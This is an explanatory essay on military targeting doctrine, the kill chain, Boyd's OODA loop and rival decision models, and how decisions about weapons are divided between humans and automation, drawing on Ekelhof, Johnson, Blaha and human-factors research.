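# Human and Automated Roles in Military Targeting, and the Loop Models That Describe Them

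## How armed forces choose and strike targets

Targeting is the process by which an armed force selects and ranks the things it might act against and matches a suitable response to each. This definition follows *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for US forces when several services fight together. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only in a computer network. The response need not be violent, but the dispute over automation is mostly about violent responses.

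The word "targeting" once meant little more than destroying enemy forces on the battlefield, and news reports still use it that way. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that for Western armed forces it now means a deliberate and repeated cycle of decisions that begins with political aims. Ekelhof, a legal researcher, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, so her account draws on practice as well as on manuals, which describe how staffs ought to work. The 2018 edition of the US manual is the latest publicly available, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026.

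### The targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the targeting cycle into six phases. The US version has the same six phases under slightly different names.

1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance. The commander of the joint force turns political direction into objectives that staff can measure, and states which kinds of target serve them.
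2. Target development. Intelligence and operations staff study the adversary, identify particular targets and check each one. Valid targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to them. Protected places such as hospitals go on a no-strike list.
3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would have the desired effect on each target. They also carry out collateral damage estimation, a procedure that predicts the harm to civilians and civilian objects.
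4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to the air, land, sea and special operations commands to engage the targets on it.
5. Mission planning and force execution. Units plan their own missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Assessment. Staff judge the damage, the effect on the adversary and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings feed the next round of phase 1.

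Before this process begins, the North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, decides whether to intervene and approves broad target sets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. Selection therefore starts before any officer looks at a particular object. The phases overlap, and staff move back and forth between them.

Phase 2 takes much of the time. Ekelhof divides it into analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation. The analysis can take months, because staff look for the point in a whole system where a strike would matter. In Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery, a bomb in the wrong place could start a large fire, endanger the population and ruin a plant that the attacker may later have to pay to rebuild. In vetting, staff check whether the intelligence is correct, for example whether a building really houses a command post. In validation, they check whether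 striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and with policy. They then nominate the target for possible attack and rank it against the others.

NATO members have repeatedly overestimated how fast they can do this work. Ekelhof reports that they ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. More staff would help, but Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior US defence intelligence official, told her that supply would never equal demand. This shortage is one of the main reasons armed forces want software for the task.

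### The kill chain

In phase 5, staff take each target through a shorter sequence, commonly called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Finding a target means detecting something and deciding that it deserves attention. Fixing it means identifying it, calculating its position accurately enough for a weapon, and estimating how long the chance to strike will last. Tracking it means keeping sensors on it so that its identity stays certain and analysts can watch how civilians move around it. In the fourth step, itself called "target", staff choose the weapon, check legal and other restrictions, make sure that no friendly forces are in the way, and obtain final approval. The unit engages the target in the fifth step, and analysts assess the result in the sixth. NATO adds a step called "exploit" before the assessment, for opportunities that the strike opens up.

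### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets known in advance, such as a bridge or an ammunition depot. These targets pass through the full cycle, and the force either schedules the strike for a set time or keeps it ready on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that staff identify, too late for this process. Some are unexpected, while others were already on a list but nobody had selected them for the current period, usually 24 hours.

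Ekelhof describes dynamic targeting as the same steps carried out in less time. Making some decisions in advance helps shorten the process. For time-sensitive targets, which are urgent and fleeting, a NATO commander approves a matrix beforehand that sets out which categories of target qualify, who may approve a strike, how much collateral damage that person may accept, and what risk is tolerable. A strike that takes minutes therefore depends on choices that people made days or weeks earlier without having seen the target.

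Self-defence falls outside both kinds of targeting. A soldier under fire, or a ship with a missile coming at it, does not go through this cycle, so Ekelhof leaves defensive weapons out of her analysis.

### Who decides what

Intelligence analysts establish what a target is, where it is, what it does for the adversary and how much that matters. Ekelhof heard one official at the Pentagon estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. That figure is an impression, but it is consistent with how much of the work falls in phase 2.

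Targeting officers use those facts to build the case for a target. They coordinate target nominations, resolve clashes between them and maintain the target lists, while weapons specialists propose the means of attack. Legal advisers review targets against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when and how a force may fight. These rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. A lawyer can ask for more intelligence before giving advice, but the commander makes the decision.

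The commander approves the target and the strike and is responsible for both. NATO calls the power to approve a strike "target engagement authority", and a senior commander can delegate it. Approval within the alliance may not be enough, because member states can keep the final say over their own aircraft and weapons.

The weapon operator, such as a pilot or a missile crew, acts last. Operators still have their own legal duties when they carry out an order. They must act on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained.

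### Three legal rules

The law of armed conflict governs attacks mainly through three rules, and all the people above apply them in some form.

Distinction means that a force may attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A tank is easy to classify, but a power station that supplies both a barracks and a town requires a judgement about how the enemy uses it now, which may have changed since last week. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection while they do so, and NATO members disagree on what counts as taking part. They also disagree on what to presume in cases of doubt. NATO tells its staffs to presume that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation to that sentence in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that the presumption could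 require more certainty than combat allows.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A collateral damage estimate can predict the civilian harm, but NATO treats it only as an aid to the commander's judgement. Even when the predicted harm is within a level that higher command has authorised, the commander must decide whether it would be excessive for the particular target.

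Precautions are the steps a force must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon, angle or hour that does the least harm, and calling off the attack if the facts change. The force must take every feasible precaution, meaning every one that is practicable in the circumstances. Someone therefore has to judge whether watching for another half hour is practicable or would let the target escape.

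### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation usually sort systems by where the human stands in relation to a decision loop.

A human is in the loop when the machine cannot strike until a person approves that strike. Ekelhof mentions uncrewed combat aircraft that can reportedly identify a threat on their own and then send the data to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack.

A human is on the loop when the machine can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles. Steel (2021) writes in *Hyperwar* that Phalanx, in its autonomous mode, selects targets by radar, evaluates the threat and fires, and that a human can abort.

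A human is out of the loop when a machine, once activated, selects and strikes targets and no one can intervene. An example would be a munition that flies beyond radio range, searches an area and dives on the first vehicle that matches a stored pattern. Real examples are harder to confirm. Steel cites an experimental drone swarm, but the difficulty of steering many drones at once does not prove that they would attack unsupervised. The Turkish news outlet Anews cautions that public information often leaves unclear what role humans played in a given attack. Steel also concedes that the lines between the three categories are not always clear.

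A separate distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a current American example built from software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. Anews points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Phalanx in its autonomous mode and the imaginary munition are both autonomous weapon systems, but a remotely piloted drone whose crew chooses the target and fires is not.

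### A launcher beside a road

In a fictional example, a surveillance drone films a long, eight-wheeled truck parked beside a road that villagers use to reach a market. The truck looks like a mobile missile launcher, and a launcher of that type could hit an airbase that evening. Weeks earlier, the alliance had approved missile forces as a target set, and the commander had put mobile launchers in the matrix of time-sensitive targets. The table lists the decisions that remain between the first sighting and the strike.

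| | Decision | Who takes it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the truck deserve a closer look? | Analyst watching the video | Find |
| 2 | Is it a launcher, or a crane, a wreck or a decoy? | Intelligence analysts | Fix |
| 3 | Exactly where is it, and how long will it stay? | Analysts and location specialists | Fix |
| 4 | Which sensors leave other work to watch it? | Operations staff | Track |
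| 5 | Which weapon would disable it with least harm to the road and its users? | Targeting officer and weapons specialist | Target |
| 6 | How many civilians would the strike probably hurt? | Collateral damage analyst | Target |
| 7 | Would the attack comply with the law and the rules of engagement? | Legal adviser, who advises the commander | Target |
| 8 | Strike now, wait for the traffic to thin, or let it go? | Commander with engagement authority | Target |
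| 9 | Does the scene still match what the commander approved? | Weapon operator | Engage |

Most people would call decision 8 the targeting decision, but the commander bases it on an identification and a harm estimate that others have made. If the analysts at decision 2 have mistaken a crane for a launcher, the missile will hit a civilian vehicle even if the legal advice and the harm estimate were prepared carefully. Facts can also change after approval. If a bus stops beside the truck, the estimate no longer holds, and the operator has to hold fire until someone reassesses the strike.

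Software could contribute to the decisions in nearly every row without controlling a weapon. Ekelhof describes a US intelligence project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when one moves from a harmless to a threatening posture. Such a program would affect decisions 1 and 2, and the people making later decisions would work with what it had picked out.

Ekelhof's central argument is that people select targets in several phases of the targeting cycle, mostly before a weapon is involved, and exercise control across the whole cycle. She was responding to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had framed the debate around the "critical functions" of a weapon, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. Software that filters the data an analyst sees, or labels a figure in a video as hostile, can therefore shape a strike as much as a machine that fires, and possibly more.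 She does not conclude that automation must reduce control, since better information could give commanders more of it. But what each person or machine does limits what can be decided later in the cycle.

Some evidence from drone warfare supports her. The Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, studied operational data from American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan and found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. Human crews operated those drones, so the finding applies to autonomous systems only by analogy.

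Ekelhof acknowledges that spreading control over many people gives more of them the chance to make a mistake, or to assume that somebody else has checked, as well as the chance to catch one. Some links in the chain also matter more than others. The analyst who first noticed the truck cannot know about the bus, and only someone who is still watching at decision 9 and can still stop the missile can act on it.

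## The observe–orient–decide–act loop and its rivals

Military writers who speak of a human in, on or out of "the loop" often mean the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in conflict with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, worked on it from the 1970s until shortly before his death in 1997. Blaha writes in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* that some specialists treat it as the accepted model of command and control.

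The kill chain lists the tasks in a single strike. Boyd's model is more general and covers any person or organisation that has to act while an opponent is also acting. It describes the opponent in the same terms.

### From air combat to a theory of conflict

Boyd flew at the very end of the Korean War, taught fighter tactics for six years and later helped to design the F-15 and the F-16. After he retired in 1975, he put his ideas into long slide briefings, which he kept revising and which appeared as a book only after his death. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) starts with fighter aircraft. A pilot whose aircraft gains and loses energy faster than the enemy's, and turns more tightly, can choose when to fight. Such a pilot can make a pursuer overshoot, or stay behind a defender who is turning hard. Boyd called these abrupt changes in energy and direction "fast transients".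 One of his examples was the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea.

In "Patterns of Conflict", his main briefing, Boyd generalised the idea. To win, he argued, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's observation–orientation–decision–action loop. This is meant to confuse the adversary. If the situation keeps changing before the adversary has understood it, the adversary's mental picture stops matching events, leading it to overreact to some things and underreact to others. A force can speed up its own loop or slow down the adversary's, for example by distorting what the adversary's sensors pick up.

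Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" (1976) had already described how people form and replace such mental pictures. They break existing concepts into parts, which he called "destructive deduction", and then join parts from different places into a new concept, which he called "creative induction". He later illustrated this with a snowmobile built from skis, an outboard motor, handlebars and rubber treads.

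The essay uses three results from mathematics and physics to explain why people must keep doing this. Gödel proved that certain formal systems cannot prove their own consistency. Heisenberg showed that nobody can determine a particle's velocity and position exactly at the same time. Boyd wrote this as ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m, where ΔV and ΔQ are the uncertainties in velocity and position, h is Planck's constant and m is the mass. (Physics textbooks give a smaller lower limit, h/4πm.) The second law of thermodynamics states that entropy, roughly disorder, increases in a closed system. Boyd concluded that if people only refine one picture of reality from the inside, it will fit reality less and less until they go outside it and build another.

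*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reports that some critics call this pseudoscience. Slightly East of New's *How Boyd used Gödel, Heisenberg, and the Second Law* (2017), a post by someone who worked with Boyd on the essay, denies that he meant the three results as mere analogies. If he meant them literally, the objection is harder to answer, because an intelligence staff is not a formal system of arithmetic and Heisenberg's relation has no noticeable effect on anything as large as a truck. But analysts who look only for evidence that fits their existing picture can still be wrong for a long time without noticing, and this practical claim does not depend on the physics.

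### The stages and the paths between them

Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, writes that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of the loop as four arrows in a circle. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd used the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but did not write down what the loop was. As late as 1989, he described four steps in a line. His full sketch dates from 28 June 1995 and belongs to a short last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing". Air University's *Errata* prints the sketch with all its labels.

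In the first stage, observation, a person takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the effects of earlier actions. For the truck beside the market road, these observations come from the drone's video and any other incoming reports.

Orientation turns the observations into a picture of what is going on. Boyd named five things that shape it: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that take old pictures apart and make new ones. Years of looking at missile launchers will change what an analyst sees in the video, and so will knowing which day the market opens.

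The decision is a choice among courses of action. Boyd also labelled it a "hypothesis", because the person deciding cannot know that the choice will work, and he labelled the action a "test" for the same reason.

Each stage passes information to the next, and both decision and action feed back to observation. Blaha points out that action has no other feedback path. The results of a strike can therefore affect later decisions only after someone has observed them and used them to update their understanding of the situation. This is why the assessment step of the kill chain matters even when the target is clearly gone.

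The sketch also has two arrows from orientation labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation, because what people believe about a situation determines where they look. The other goes to action, bypassing the decision. For example, a trained pilot who sees an opponent's wing drop turns with it at once, without comparing options. Boyd wanted organisations to work this way too. He admired German commanders who relied on trust and shared training so that subordinates could act together with few explicit orders.

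In deliberate strikes, targeting doctrine intentionally blocks that second arrow by requiring a separate decision from a commander. Phalanx in its autonomous mode is closer to the direct path. The comparison is loose, since Boyd was describing human skill, but it helps clarify the dispute over autonomous weapons, much of which is about when an identification may lead directly to an attack.

Feedback to observation carries its own risk. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* uses the term "incestuous amplification" for cases in which orientation distorts what people observe, and gives targeting decisions in drone warfare as an example. Analysts who expect a launcher may point their sensors at whatever would confirm one, and each further hour of video then makes them more confident but no more accurate.

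### Speed or orientation

In the popular reading of Boyd, the side that completes the cycle faster wins. After the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and news presenters attributed the American victory to the coalition's getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. Current plans for military AI use similar language. Johnson cites a Pentagon report that sets the goal of a faster decision cycle than the adversary's for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link sensors and commanders across all the services. He also cites researchers writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, who expect AI to automate the loop for commanding autonomous weapons.

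Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer and scholar who wrote a book on Boyd's sources, reads him differently. Osinga considers orientation the critical stage because it governs what people observe, which options occur to them and how they act. A fast cycle with a bad orientation produces wrong actions sooner. He treats the later briefings as exploring and refining the essay and "Patterns of Conflict". This reading gives the 1995 sketch more weight than the early slides on tempo.

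Boyd's texts support both readings. The early slide recommends a faster tempo, but in "Organic Design for Command and Control", a later briefing, Boyd warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and finally chaos in one's own force. He also held that higher levels of command must work at a slower rhythm than lower ones, or the whole organisation loses cohesion. Hammond adds that a commander can gain by slowing down as well as by speeding up. Blaha similarly argues that because people can only think so fast, the model is better used to predict what an opponent will decide.

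Boyd's argument in the same briefing applies directly to automation. He was responding to American failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. He complained that the institutional remedy was more sensors, computers and communications, all tied into one giant system. He thought this treated hardware as the solution and neglected the understanding among the people who used it. A programme that cites Boyd as a reason to buy faster networks therefore relies on one part of his argument while contradicting another.

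The loop is not a tested theory under either reading. Critics whom Johnson cites say that it has little to offer outside air combat and that no evidence could refute it. Johnson largely accepts the second point and defends the loop as a helpful analogy. Limiting it to an analogy is fair, because almost any victory can be explained afterwards as getting inside the loser's loop, unless somebody measured both sides' cycles at the time.

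### Rival models

Other researchers have modeled the same process in ways that are easier to test or build. Joseph Wohl's 1981 model, developed from work on air force command, has four stages: stimulus, hypothesis, option and response. The stimulus is the incoming data, hypotheses are possible explanations of the data, options are possible actions, and the response carries out the chosen option. Wohl thus separates uncertainty about what is happening from uncertainty about what to do. For example, the truck may be a launcher, a crane, a wreck or a decoy, and the commander may strike, wait or let it go. Boyd's orientation stage can hide the fact that several explanations are still open. Boyd also uses "hypothesis" to mean a choice of action, whereas Wohl uses it to mean an explanation of the facts.

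In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An analyst might see the truck and the villagers, understand that the truck is preparing to launch, and expect the road to be empty in an hour. Boyd treats projection as part of orientation. Endsley also separates awareness from the decision, so in her model a person can understand a situation well and still choose badly. Experimenters can measure her levels by freezing a simulation and asking participants what is on the screen, what it means and what comes next.

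Gary Klein, a psychologist, interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a familiar type of fire, which told them what to expect and how to respond. They then imagined carrying out the usual response, and if they foresaw a problem, they adjusted it or considered another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision. It could explain how Boyd's direct path from orientation to action works, and it reduces the decision stage to mentally rehearsing one option. It works where people have had long practice with accurate feedback. An analyst who has seen a hundred launchers but has never learned which were decoys lacks that feedback. The method is also in tension with the legal rule on precautions, because a commander who rehearses only one option may miss a less harmful one.

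David Bryant argued in 2006 that minor changes could not make the OODA loop adequate for modern command and control. His alternative, as Blaha summarises it, has four stages: critique, explore, compare and adapt. It uses two models: a conceptual model of how the operation should go and a situation model of its current state. Staff examine the conceptual model to find out what they need to know, gather that information, and compare the two models. They then adapt the plan or their actions. Bryant's cycle begins with a purpose, whereas the simple version of Boyd's begins with whatever data the sensors supply. Bryant's criticism applies to the circle of four arrows that most staffs know, but less to the 1995 sketch, in which orientation guides observation.

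Robotics has its own cycle, sense–plan–act, which engineers used from the late 1960s. The robot takes readings, builds an internal model of its surroundings, computes a plan and carries it out. Its advantage over Boyd's sketch is that engineers can program it. The cycle has no stage for orientation in Boyd's sense, because the designers choose the model's categories in advance. It also fails when the world changes during planning. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks responded by building robots in which simple layers connected sensors almost directly to motors, without a central plan.

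| Model | Taking in information | Making sense of it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Observe | Orient | Decide, or skip this by implicit guidance | Act |
| Wohl | Stimulus | Hypotheses | Options | Response |
| Endsley | Perception | Comprehension and projection | Outside the three levels | Outside the three levels |
| Klein | Noticing cues | Recognising a familiar type | Rehearsing one option in the mind | Carrying it out |
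| Bryant | Explore, guided by a critique of the plan | Compare plan and situation | Adapt | Part of adapting |
| Sense–plan–act | Sense | World model with fixed categories | Plan | Act |

Several authors have tried to repair Boyd's loop instead of replacing it. Blaha describes a modular version by Rousseau and Breton, which programmers can build into software agents, and one by Brehmer, which adds the delays that Boyd's diagram leaves out. She also cites reviews that found more similarities than differences among all these models. Every model treats taking in information and acting in much the same way. The remaining differences that matter for automation are mostly in how the models describe people making sense of a situation and whether they treat choosing as a separate event.

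### Tempo and the human step

If speed is the aim, simple arithmetic shows where the pressure will fall. Suppose that a force needs 60 minutes to go from the first observation of a target to the strike. Human approval takes 10 of those minutes, and the other stages take 50. If machines speed up the other stages by a factor *s*, the length of the cycle in minutes is

T = 10 + 50/*s*

If the other stages run ten times faster, they take 5 minutes and the whole cycle takes 15. Approval still takes 10 minutes, so its share of the cycle rises from one-sixth to two-thirds.

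| Speed-up of the other stages | Whole cycle | Share taken by approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 2 times | 35 minutes | 29% |
| 5 times | 20 minutes | 50% |
| 10 times | 15 minutes | 67% |
| 100 times | 10.5 minutes | 95% |

Automating the other stages cannot bring the cycle below the 10 minutes that approval takes, so it can make the cycle at most six times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Once the cycle is down to 15 minutes, halving the approval time saves 5 minutes, as much as making all the other stages instantaneous. An officer who wants a faster force will then look for ways to shorten approval, even if nobody has found fault with it.

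The pressure is greater when there are many targets. If the machines produce a new candidate every 5 minutes and one commander needs 10 minutes for each, the backlog grows by 6 an hour. To keep up, the force can appoint a second commander, discard candidates, or let the commander spend only 5 minutes on each.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the steps happen one after another and that everything except approval can be sped up. Real cycles contain other fixed delays, such as a missile's flight. If the flight takes 6 of the original 50 minutes, speeding up the remaining 44 tenfold gives a cycle of 20.4 minutes, about half of which is approval. A force can also shorten the wait without removing the person by making decisions earlier, as NATO does with its matrix for time-sensitive targets, or by letting a lawyer start work while analysts are still checking the identification.

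The value of a saved minute also depends on the target. If a launcher will stay for 20 minutes, a 15-minute cycle is fast enough to strike it, and shortening the cycle to 10 minutes gains nothing. If it will leave in 12 minutes, only the 10-minute cycle is fast enough. Striking more often also produces more mistakes in the same time. Suppose that one identification in twenty is wrong and nobody catches it. A force that strikes once an hour makes one such mistake in 20 hours. At four strikes an hour it makes four, although its analysts and machines are no less accurate. Approval is one of the stages at which somebody might catch the mistake, so the cycle time alone cannot show whether the 10 minutes it takes are wasted.

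### Whether a machine can run the loop

Machines already run a loop in a limited sense, as Phalanx does in its autonomous mode. The dispute is over whether a machine can do anything that should be called orientation outside such narrow settings.

Johnson thinks the AI of his time could not replace human judgement in the observe–orient–decide–act loop. He accepts that automation helps where information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable, but argues that those conditions seldom last in war, because the opponent reacts, deceives and changes the rules. Machine learning infers patterns from past data, and some situations, such as a nuclear crisis, have almost none, so designers would have to rely on simulations. People facing something new can reason to the best available explanation and reflect on their own thinking. Johnson mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983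 judged that an automated warning of an incoming missile was false. One good judgement does not show that people are generally better at this, and Johnson grants that human intuition also produces biases and blind spots.

His argument is also about values. Someone has to decide which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when restraint is better than pressure. No data set contains the correct answers to these questions, and an algorithm that pursues a fixed goal will leave out whatever its designers did not encode.

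Johnson does not think that militaries could limit machines to tactical tasks and leave strategy to humans, as many people would suggest. A small strike can have large political effects, including escalation, and staff under stress tend to defer to a machine's output. Software that selects what people see also influences their judgement before they make a decision, as Ekelhof also argues. Johnson expects automation to disrupt the chain of command as well. Junior leaders would have to judge mid-fight whether a prediction was reliable, and senior officers with live access to every sensor would be tempted to direct small units from a distance. Boyd warned against such interference because it destroys the trust that quick, decentralised action depends on.

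Johnson's 2022 argument covers only "narrow" AI systems, which perform specific tasks. The limits he describes need to be checked again for each new generation of systems, including the agent-based tool that Tucker described in 2026. Johnson concedes that a machine with general, human-level intelligence could complete the whole loop without human help and might outwit any human adversary, so he does not claim that orientation is beyond machines in principle. His point about values depends less on the technology of the time, because he doubts that even such a machine would care about the moral side of war.

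Blaha instead asks what a loop for a machine would contain. She keeps Boyd's four stages but changes the contents of orientation. Chip design replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence", meaning learned parameters, databases and algorithms, replaces previous experience. New information and analysis and synthesis remain but work differently. She also adds a sixth element to orientation, models of the human user. A fighter aircraft could monitor its own condition through more than a thousand data streams and also predict whether its pilot was about to lose consciousness from lack of oxygen. Blaha regards such models as an advantage over people, who cannot be programmed to reason like machines.

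She also describes two ways of joining a human loop to a machine loop. In the first, the loops run side by side and exchange messages, as when an uncrewed aircraft flies out of contact and reports later. Each can work at its own speed, but a message may wait before the other side reads it. In the second, the output of one loop is the input of the other. This suits work such as controlling satellites, where the human learns of events only through the machine. Because the human can check the machine's conclusion only against what the machine supplies, Blaha wants the machine to show how it reached its decision as well as what it did.

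Blaha's proposal is a conceptual sketch and reports no experiment. Some of its parallels are weak. An analyst can use cultural traditions to judge what a line of people with baskets is probably doing on a market morning, but an operating system has no equivalent. Blaha also expected that designers would rarely let machines take actions known to harm people, least of all in war. She had mainly analysis and display in mind, so her model gives little support for automating the strike itself.

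Still, she makes a point that Johnson has to answer. She wants the machine to fill the same place in the cycle as the human process, without imitating it. Phalanx can recognise a missile by its speed and course without having a culture or an upbringing. On this view, a machine can lack intuition as long as its picture of the situation is accurate enough for the task, which testers can check.

In the truck case, testers can do this for the second decision. They can show a system thousands of images of launchers, cranes, wrecks and decoys, and compare its errors with those of trained analysts. They can also include objects new to the system, to see whether it flags them as unknown. They cannot do the same for the eighth decision, in which the commander weighs the expected harm to people on the road against the value of stopping the launcher. Commanders themselves disagree about such cases,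 and there is no set of correct answers for scoring either them or a machine.

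## Ways of dividing a decision between human and machine

Identifying a truck as a launcher and deciding whether to strike it are separate tasks, so a force can give one to a machine and keep the other for an officer. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, call this division of tasks "function allocation". They developed their methods for aircraft, control rooms and underwater robots, and writers on weapons later adopted them.

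### Lists and levels

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. On his list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to divide up a job, giving each task to whichever was better at it.

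Parts of the list are out of date, since software now recognises many kinds of object in images. The method also has a weakness that better machines do not remove. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to search drone video and now checks a program's alerts has a new task that was on neither side of the list.

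Fitts's method also gave each task entirely to either the human or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described intermediate arrangements. They studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. A person on the surface had to operate these over a slow, noisy link, so it made sense for a computer on the vehicle to do some of the work. They ranked the arrangements in ten levels. In the later version by Parasuraman and his co-authors, the levels are roughly as follows.

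1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
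10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. If the person does nothing, the strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. The loop terms fit the higher levels less well. At level 7 the person learns of an action only after it has happened, but may still be able to prevent a second shot after learning of the first. The scale does not record whether anyone can interrupt an action that has started.

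### Four stages

The ten levels mostly describe how a decision is made after the facts have been gathered. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" of automation for the stage that a machine supports and "level" for how control is split between human and machine.

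In the truck case, software that picks the vehicle out of hours of video is acquiring information. If it combines the video with a radar track and labels the vehicle a launcher, it is analysing information. Recommending an immediate strike with a particular missile belongs to the third stage, and steering the missile to the fourth. The level of automation can differ between stages. Software can identify the vehicle fully automatically and leave a commander to decide without help, or analysts can identify it and enter the result into a program that selects the weapon.

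The table applies the four stages to three generic systems. The ratings are rough judgements, and a real product could differ from them.

| Stage | Remotely piloted drone | Target-nomination software with human approval | Automatic close-in defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: the crew points the camera and chooses where to look | High: the software collects and filters data from many sensors | High: radar searches for and tracks incoming objects |
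| Analysing it | Low: the crew and analysts interpret the video | High: the software classifies objects and ranks them | High: a computer works out speed, course and threat |
| Selecting a decision | Low: a commander chooses, on advice from staff | Middle: the software proposes a target and a person accepts or rejects it | High: the gun selects a target and fires unless someone stops it |
| Carrying it out | Mixed: the crew releases the weapon, which may guide itself | None: a separate unit makes the strike | High: the gun aims and fires |

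The gun's profile differs clearly from the other two, as the loop terms would suggest. The drone and the nomination software both have a human in the loop, but their profiles differ most in the first two stages, before anyone is asked for approval. The drone's crew forms its own view of the scene from the video and can move the camera or wait if something looks odd. The person who approves a nomination starts from an object that software has already found, labelled and ranked.

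Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers. The software nominates 20 vehicles, eight of them launchers. Even an officer who rejects all 12 wrong nominations cannot catch the two launchers the software missed, because they never appeared on the screen. A drone crew watching a single road might have found only one of the ten, so the software may still be the better tool. But the officer can correct only wrong nominations, and may have little to judge them by except what the software supplies.

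Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets and autonomous weapons are separate kinds of system, and that a criticism of one will not always apply to another. For instance, an objection to machines that fire by themselves does not apply to nomination software, which suggests targets but does not fire. The worry that an officer will accept a bad suggestion applies to nomination software, but hardly to an autonomous weapon that makes no suggestions.

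### More automation, and what it costs when it fails

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber write that researchers were interested in intermediate levels of automation because they hoped operators who kept part of the task would stay aware of the situation and cope better if they had to take over. Experiments gave conflicting results on whether this worked.

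Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis in 2014. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The team counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, or if it supported a later stage. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment it ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, treating results as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a coefficient called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

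τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of systems in which the more automated one scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. If performance rises from a low to a middle degree of automation and then falls halfway back at a high degree, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means the reverse.

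| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation stopped and they had to do the task by hand. Their workload also seemed lighter, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team called the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

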